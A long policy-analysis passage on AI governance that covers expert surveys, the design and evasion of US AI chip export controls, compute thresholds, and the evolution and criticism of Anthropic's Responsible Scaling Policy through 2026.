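In the United States, many people with national security experience now say they want binding rules, at least for some uses of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026 and reported the results in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 42 who completed the cybersecurity section, 93% favoured mandatory regulation to reduce cyber risks from AI. Another 42 answered the questions on nuclear weapons, and 72% of them wanted confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about how AI is used in nuclear command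 systems.

The security experts' 93% support for mandatory rules contrasts sharply with the views of RAND's panel, but the questions again differed. The security experts said what they wanted for one kind of risk, while RAND's panel also judged whether such rules could happen. The security survey had only 42 respondents, and its funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for AI regulation. But many of the respondents were serving or former officials with long experience of how Washington handles security threats, whereas some of the other surveys polled AI safety researchers.

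Their support may not make regulation much more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that agreement in anonymous answers had not led to many public calls for mandatory rules. A former under secretary who favours a rule but does not say so publicly does little to get it passed. Many respondents also doubted that international norms and diplomacy would reduce the risks, even though they asked for confidence-building measures. Mauro recounts that at the launch event, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute suggested looking for actions the government could take under existing executive powers, because Congress was slower than usual.

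Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about whether AI governance measures will be adopted. The Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organisation and think tank, ran a survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80% scored the likely coherence of international AI governance in 2035 below 50 out of 100, where 100 means that all major countries follow common rules with means of enforcement. The median score was 29. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI.

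The survey asked respondents for forecasts, not which interventions they would choose, so it only indicates how likely measures are to be adopted, and it mainly covers international ones. The respondents were CFR members and members of partner institutes abroad. Of those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. While 73% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, only 39% said the same about technical developments in AI. They are probably better at judging whether governments will cooperate than what governments will need to do about the technology.

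In the questionnaire for *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR listed seven events and asked experts how much each would change their forecast if it happened within three years. More than 70% said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% said the same of a binding treaty, which is close to true by definition. Large protests divided respondents more, with 44% expecting them to make governance more coherent and 35% expecting little effect. The accident result is CFR's most quoted finding, but Brandt and Segal overstate it in their short summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. They write that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change", but CFR didn't ask which trigger was most likely.

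The answers support the idea of a policy window. Most of these experts think that a measure with little chance of adoption today would have a better chance after a serious accident. That is a reason to draft proposals in advance, as the researchers at Georgetown did with export controls. The answers are less helpful for judging how long the wait would be, or whether a panicked government would choose a careful draft over a worse one.

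### Where AI safety leaders would put more resources

Someone choosing a career also needs to know the third factor in the yardstick, how much one more person would improve a measure's chances. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected something close to this for technical research. They asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 for importance and for tractability, defined as whether $10 million could buy significant progress. With separate scores, a funder can tell an unimportant area from an important one where money would not help. The experts mostly rated areas they knew first-hand, which makes the scores better informed, though people may be too hopeful about their own specialities.

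The surveys of governance measures mostly lack such a score. The nearest substitute is a question put to attendees of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in work on extinction and similar risks. The organisers published the answers of the 59 attendees who consented. Half of them put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25% or more.

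The attendees could name up to three of 14 sub-fields as most needing significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States also ranked in the top group. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered (15%).

A low rank on this question means that most attendees would put the next large sum elsewhere, not that they think technical research unimportant. They may have thought other work was more neglected. But by late 2025 nearly as many people worked on the non-technical side of AI safety as on the technical side, so neglect of governance as a whole can't explain much of the result. Advocacy may still be short of people, since the head count doesn't separate advocates from policy researchers. Or the attendees may have thought that politics would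 determine how the next few years went.

The organisers also asked which kinds of risk should get more resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). Takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest, with an average of 0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the main concern of technical research, averaged −0.14. People who thought general AI would probably arrive by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. One attendee explained that all the risks deserved much more support, so the answers reflected which seemed most neglected. A low score therefore may not mean that a risk seemed minor.

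Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to presenting these answers as the view of the field's leaders. He argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and had then given them memos by prominent members of the same group, several of which promoted the risk of takeover by humans as a priority. He thought the poll therefore repeated the group's existing views. He guessed that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also found the question about resources ambiguous, because some people would have answered as if the total budget could grow and others as if it were fixed.

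An organiser agreed about selection, since the event was about existential risk, but thought the memos had mattered less than Kulveit supposed. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos on the dangers of AI that obeys its owners did well in those votes, while some of the recommended ones did not. Many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading much, though the organiser lacked full data on this.

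Kulveit's complaint about the memos weakens the result on human takeover more than the ranking of sub-fields, because human takeover was the topic the memos promoted. The complaint about invitations affects both. Another commenter listed five groups outside the Summit's usual circle, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has moved from technical research to policy. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. Inviting more of the missing people might not have changed the ranking much, because campaigners for a pause would presumably have voted for advocacy and academic researchers might have voted for technical work.

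The ranking is of limited use to someone who has already decided on governance, because "policy and governance" was a single option on the list. Respondents who chose it could have had the audit law or the disclosure scheme in mind.

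## US controls on AI chip exports

The experts in those surveys were mostly judging measures that no government had tried. The United States, however, has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, long enough to see how officials wrote the rules, how companies got around them and how two administrations changed them.

US controls on AI chip exports are the largest experiment so far in compute governance, which means influencing AI development through the chips and data centres it depends on. Girish Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build a model. People can copy data and algorithms easily and in secret, but chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them and regulators can count them and measure their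 performance. Training a frontier model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large, power-intensive data centre that is hard to hide. A few companies dominate the main steps of chip production, such as design, fabrication and making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms.

A government can use these features to see who is developing advanced AI and influence who gets to build it. Since 2022, the concentration of suppliers has held up best, while the other three have been weaker in practice than in theory.

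### The A800 and the 2023 repair

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, announced the first rule on 7 October 2022. That month, its assistant secretary for export administration said the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage in advanced chips and would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). Kendler's reasons were military planning, weapons, surveillance and disinformation. They did not include loss of control of AI, so any effect the export rules have on that risk is a by-product.

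The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for arithmetic, found by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Multiplying by bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800. The second was a communication rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, which matters because developers split the training of a large model across many chips that must keep exchanging results.

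Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI work, reached both limits. Its data sheet lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992, 4% over the limit. Its data rate was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit.

| | 2022 limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic score | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Data rate (GB/s) | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Restricted in 2022? | only if it reaches both | yes | no |
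| Restricted after the 2023 repair? | | yes | yes |

Nvidia offered the A800 to Chinese customers as a replacement for the A100. According to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, the chip had a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia said it met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, so its engineers had probably designed the chip before BIS published the rule. They had some warning, because Nvidia had disclosed weeks before the rule that the government was restricting sales of the A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia also sold the H800, a version of the H100 with slower communication between chips.

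The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so lowering one specification was enough to avoid them. Engineers can make up for some of the lost speed by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fixed the rule. The agency's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes how it dropped the communication limit and kept the arithmetic one, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. BIS also added a limit on performance density to prevent another workaround. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains that performance density is the arithmetic score divided by the chip's area, and that chips above a minimum level of performance are banned at a density of 5.92. The A100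 scores 4,992 and measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have scored only 2,496, and customers could have bought two. But each half would still have had a density of about 6.0, so it would have been banned.

Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making a powerful chip for China, because the US would update the rules to cover it. Nvidia still designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new limits. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* reports that roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips.

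The revised rule took effect on 17 November 2023, more than a year after the original. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had consulted its industry advisory committees before October 2022 but had not published a draft for comment. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS defended its speed on the grounds that a six-month delay, for example, would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. A public draft might have exposed the A800 problem, but buyers would also have learned from it what to order. One commenter complained that the rule could be understood only by a small group of people with expertise in both export law and semiconductors, a group that technical governance careers are meant to enlarge. BIS disagreed with the complaint but simplified the calculation.

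### Reversals and the rules now in force

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also controlled some model weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that American companies and allied governments protested, and that in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Policy on the H20 changed just as quickly, with the government telling Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, then saying in July that it would grant licences.

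The next change went further. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since 15 January 2026, officials consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where previously they presumed that they would refuse. Eligible chips must score below 21,000, more than four times the original limit, and the A100 now qualifies easily. BIS attached conditions:

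- Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- Exports cannot delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chips match their stated specifications.
- The buyer must screen its own remote customers.

Laboratory tests should make it harder to misstate a chip's performance, but a company can still design a chip whose true performance is just below the 21,000 threshold.

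The House of Representatives moved in the opposite direction that month, voting by a large majority for a bill that would bring remote access to chips under export law. The existing controls covered the movement of chips, but a company in Shenzhen could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. Epoch AI noted in its April 2026 work on smuggling that the controls generally permitted this, subject to restrictions on particular users and uses. In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the bill among the measures on the way.

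The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without waiting for the Senate. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any overseas data centre that the exporter knows will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts the kind of recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Unless the chips are for American companies, exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

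According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a combined score above 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. About 2,400 A100s would reach that limit. Together they could perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days at 40% of capacity. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 imply that its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so a customer at the limit could repeat it in a little over four months. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The limit should therefore keep a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one overseas data centre, but not from training a good one. A company might get further by renting capacity in several unlinked data centres.

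The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked for public comments on cloud computing in October 2023, so the gap stayed open for three years after officials publicly identified it. The politics probably changed. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported divisions within the administration over overseas chip sales. BIS's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Someone who had joined BIS to influence this policy might have found the decisions being made elsewhere.

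These changes came quickly because they were made by executive action. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that BIS relied on a 2018 law that lets it impose controls without prior notice or comment. That makes chip controls much easier to adopt than a law requiring audits, but a later administration can loosen them just as easily. The general policy of keeping the best chips from China has survived a change of president, though which chips count as the best has changed considerably.

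### Smuggling and location checks

Officials can withhold chips from a buyer only if they know who the buyer is. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts that statement with Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

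One of the two main ways researchers have estimated how many chips are smuggled into China is to extrapolate from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) did this with a probabilistic model and estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI, drawing largely on indictments and news reports, later reached a somewhat higher median estimate that was well within the CNAS range.

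The other method uses trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs agencies record goods differently and the figures include ordinary servers. Shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which Nanos and colleagues argue is too high for ordinary servers. They conclude that at least $11 billion of chips took such routes in 2026, and that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

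An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million chips with similar power needs. This estimate comes from SemiAnalysis and rests partly on private data that the firm sells. It is far above estimates based on known cases, but those probably understate the total, since successful smugglers don't appear in indictments. The scale of smuggling is uncertain by a factor of several, though Huang's testimony makes it hard to argue that the problem is trivial.

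The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require makers of controlled chips to include a way of verifying the chips' location. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and using it on a machine nearer the server.

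These checks would help most with chips that disappear after a legal sale to Malaysia or Singapore. They would not reveal who was renting the chips, and they would not cover older chips already in use unless Nvidia can add the feature through software. Governments might one day use similar technology to verify compliance with a treaty, although chips that the US government can monitor are harder to sell abroad.

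The November rule relies on people instead, requiring data centres and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It seems to have had an effect within weeks, since Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related projects. They also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

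### The effect on Chinese AI

The best evidence that the controls matter is that Chinese companies own little of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that, at the end of 2025, they owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips sold in recent years, and finds that this share has been falling. The estimate is based on chip designers' sales and excludes smuggled chips.

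ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users can access computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. That is about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100s. Most of it comes from domestic producers and the cloud. A second ChinaTalk author, without seeing the first estimate, worked backwards from what Chinese companies appear to use and reached almost the same number. That author called the second method less precise and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancelled out.

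The gap between 5% and an eighth is roughly what one would expect if the controls stopped many purchases but a good deal of computing power got through by other routes. It also suggests that the remote access rule could matter more than further limits on chip sales. Measuring the controls' effect would require knowing how much China would have bought without them, which neither number shows.

The effect on models is even harder to estimate. One approach is to convert lost computing power into lost time. Researchers have estimated that over the past decade, better methods halved the compute language models need for a given capability roughly every eight months. At that pace, a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's compute would need sixteen months (two halvings) to match what the rival can do today, and one with an eighth would need two years. The real delay is probably shorter, because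 a laboratory that starts later can learn from published research and from its rival's models, and can concentrate its chips on one large project. DeepSeek's success with H800s fits the idea that good engineers can partly overcome the handicap.

Feith, who argues for the controls in a Hudson Institute publication, notes that leaders at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages of computing power. These leaders have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage supports requests for subsidies and excuses weak results, but they also have reasons to hide weakness from investors and customers.

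### Objections to the controls

Critics have argued since the first comment period that Chinese producers would fill the gap left by American ones. Castellano (2026) claims in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that Washington may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and others a protected market, which subsidies never could. Such a market brings revenue, and Chinese developers who can't rely on Nvidia have a reason to write software for Huawei's chips.

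Huawei's main obstacle so far has been production, which having more customers doesn't solve. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and says the share could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Feith cites an estimate of 1% to 2% of American output for 2026. The 2022 rules also restricted the machines and parts that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, and these controls hold Huawei back more than the limits on Nvidia do. Someone could consistently favour selling chips to China but not the machines. The objection would be much stronger if Chinese factories overcame the shortage of memory or built their own lithography machines. The controls give them a reason to try, though China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

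The controls may also intensify the race between the two countries. If one government says it wants the largest possible lead, the other has reason to hurry and to distrust proposals for joint restraint. Supporters reply that a larger lead would let American companies slow down for safety without falling behind, but the controls don't require them to slow down. An American company that is two years ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor still has reason to hurry. Someone worried mainly about losing control of AI therefore has much weaker grounds for supporting the controls than someone worried mainly about China's military or about an authoritarian state using AI to entrench itself.

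The objection about leverage is the hardest to assess. If Chinese companies depend on American chips, the United States can threaten to cut them off, but each threat gives them more reason to find other suppliers. Selling freely preserves the dependence but supplies the computing power that the policy was supposed to deny. The January 2026 rule is an attempted compromise that allows sales but lets officials stop them at any time. Repeated reversals make it a poor compromise, because a Chinese company that saw policy on the H20 change twice in four months has good reason to buy whatever it can and prepare for the next ban.

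### Training compute as a trigger for regulation

Chip controls limit access to hardware, whereas several laws use compute to decide which developers to regulate. Under these laws, certain duties apply once a developer trains a model with more than a set number of operations, often 10^25 or 10^26. A high threshold works well for this purpose because a training run that large costs tens of millions of dollars. University laboratories and small companies won't cross it by accident, so they are spared the paperwork, and the companies that do cross it can afford to comply.

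Training compute works less well as a measure of danger because methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later, below a threshold of 10^25. As chips get cheaper, more developers can also afford runs above the old threshold, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Raising the threshold would exempt those developers but miss more of the models that better methods have made capable.

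The training total also excludes computation at the time of use. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it work on a question for longer, or by running many copies and picking the best result. Two models trained with identical compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much compute their users apply. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which passes on some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the operations.

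Chip controls are less vulnerable to this than training thresholds, because running a model takes chips too. A country short of chips can run fewer copies for less time, even if it has an excellent model. Chip controls therefore do much more to constrain a state that wants to use AI throughout its army and police than a small group that needs a single answer about a pathogen.

Supporters of thresholds can accept most of this and still use them as a first filter, with capability tests deciding what happens to models above the threshold. The threshold has to be low enough to catch models that better methods have made dangerous, and someone has to keep updating it. BIS revised its chip limits within about a year when Nvidia exposed a flaw, but a legislature may take much longer to change a number written into a statute.

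### The researchers who were ready

80,000 Hours cites research on chips at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as an example of policy research that was ready in time. CSET opened in 2019 with funding from Open Philanthropy and soon began studying which parts of the chip supply chain China could not replace. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in 2021 and advised President Biden on technology and national security. Saif Khan, who had written much of CSET's work on semiconductors, moved to the National Security Council.

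The researchers had already worked out in detail who makes what, so officials did not have to start from nothing. Some of the people who understood the analysis were also inside the government, where they could answer questions and argue with other agencies. Both contributions would have been hard to improvise in 2022, which supports Muehlhauser's advice to build skills and trust before it is clear which policy will need them. It also suggests that the research and the government jobs were worth more together than either would have been alone.

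It is unclear how much of the policy resulted from their work. Matheny left to run RAND in July 2022, three months before BIS announced the rule. The government had already restricted Huawei's access to American chip technology under President Trump, and both parties had become more hostile to China. Officials might well have limited AI chips without CSET, perhaps later or with cruder rules. Ash Carter's part in the Nunn-Lugar programme raises the same doubt. Three years of preparation didn't prevent the A800, which suggests either that the researchers had missed the problem or that the officials who chose the two limits had not absorbed their findings.

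Influencing a policy doesn't necessarily reduce risk, since the export controls may turn out mainly to have intensified the AI race.

People remember CSET's work on chips because the government later adopted a policy like those CSET had studied. Nobody has published a count of the equally careful projects that researchers began in 2019 on subjects no administration ever took up, so it is unclear how often such preparation proves useful.

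## Anthropic's safety policy and other company commitments

AI companies set limits for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework is far easier to adopt than a law because no legislature has to vote for it, but it is also easier to drop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023 and gave up its central promise in February 2026.

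### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 was for systems such as chess programs. Level 2 was for the chatbots of 2023, which could give out some dangerous information but little that a search engine could not. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree.

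Each level required its own safeguards against theft of the model and misuse by customers. At level 3, Anthropic would release a model only if expert red-teamers, people hired to defeat the safeguards, failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic stressed that this was a promise about the outcome of the tests, which is stronger than a promise to run them. It had not yet written the requirements for level 4, and warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems.

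A model improves as it trains, so it could become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). It also set a warning level low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model below that level at one test should therefore not become dangerous by the next, after only a fourfold increase.

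In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever "our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. This gave the company a reason to keep its other safety commitments, because neglecting them would delay its own products. The people who wanted the next model soonest would then have a reason to pay for the safeguards. But Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, so the policy depended on the company being strict with itself.

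The clearest test of the policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards were ready in time, so no pause was necessary, and the policy worked as intended. But eight days earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had narrowed the range of insiders that level 3 security had to withstand. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but because it could relax a standard just before having to meet it, the policy constrained the company less than it appeared to.

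### How frameworks spread

Anthropic wanted every frontier developer to adopt a policy like its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he expected competition for staff to push other companies to copy the safety methods Anthropic published. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. Once several companies followed a practice, lawmakers could make it a legal requirement, much as Schuett and colleagues had sketched in 2023.

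Events supported the first half of this theory. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also made a promise similar to Anthropic's pause clause, that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

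By 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the signatories. The number had risen from one to 12 in about a year and a half. Anthropic's example can't explain all of this increase, since the British government had asked leading developers for such policies before its summit in November 2023. Individuals outside the companies also contributed. METR grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic credited that team with helping it develop its policy.

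The frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. A company that helped make frameworks normal therefore had an effect that outlasted its own promise, because it can't repeal those laws by changing its policy.

### Whether companies keep their promises

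In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) examined what 16 companies had done about these commitments, scoring each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

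These scores probably understate compliance on security, because a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. But outsiders who rely on the promise can't tell such a company from one that doesn't protect its weights.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades how well companies manage risk, which is somewhat different from whether they keep their promises, because a company can fully keep a weak promise. It scored Anthropic's first policy 2.2 out of 5 and cut the score to 1.9 after the October 2024 revision, mainly because Anthropic had replaced some measurable thresholds with vaguer descriptions. In July 2025, on a new percentage scale, it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The low scores are more notable than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, which is too small to mean much.

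SaferAI campaigns for stricter standards, and its graders chose which practices to count and how to weight them, so other graders would produce different scores. But the first policy would deserve a good mark only if SaferAI were badly wrong about most of its criteria. Its complaint about the 2024 revision is also easy to check against the text, and qualitative thresholds are easier to reinterpret under pressure than numerical ones.

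### Anthropic drops the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new version separated what the company would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the most demanding safeguards into the second group.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's description of the policy | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks" |
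| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic delays only under conditions that depend on its competitors |
| Strongest safeguards | Anthropic's own obligation | largely recommendations for the industry |
| Reporting | assessments of particular models | regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, with outside review in some cases |

The conditions in the third row come from "Commitments Related to Competitors", an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Broadly, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over other developers, and would end the delay if it lost that lead. Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant.

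Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It said the capability thresholds had turned out less clear than expected, so tests often could neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule it out. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone, such as security good enough to stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

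The argument about pace is the most important, and it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. Anthropic was betting that others would follow, by choice or by law, before the promise became hard to keep. Companies did publish frameworks, but hardly any law required a developer to stop. Anthropic then had to either keep the promise alone or drop it, and chose to drop it before it became hard to keep.

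If every leading company promised to stop provided the others did, these conditional promises could produce a pause that no company would risk alone. But each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Without one, every company could wait for its rivals and truthfully say that its conditions had not been met.

In exchange, the reports give outsiders more regular information about the risks than they had before, and a promise Anthropic can keep may be worth more than one it would have broken. But the reports don't oblige anyone to act on the risks they describe.

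The new policy has also changed more often than the old one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between 2 April and 8 July 2026, as many editions as Anthropic had published between September 2023 and May 2025. Anthropic's pause clause lasted two years and five months, whereas most of the state policies that narrowly passed American referendums lasted a century.

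Critics objected for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". She thought the policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from existing systems. The pause clause never addressed those existing harms, so losing it matters less to people who accept her criticism than to people worried about loss of control, for whom the clause was the most important part of the policy.

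### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the nonprofit's announcement cited the February change to the pause commitments and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

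Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This breadth makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's grievance, but signatories as far apart as Verdon and Soares can't agree on what should replace Anthropic. Some signatories also run AI companies.

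The charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is partly unfair, because Anthropic announced the February rewrite in a public post and keeps the old versions online for comparison. The word "quietly" better describes the security change of May 2025. The charge about self-improving AI is harder to answer, because Anthropic agrees that the danger is real yet continues to develop the technology.

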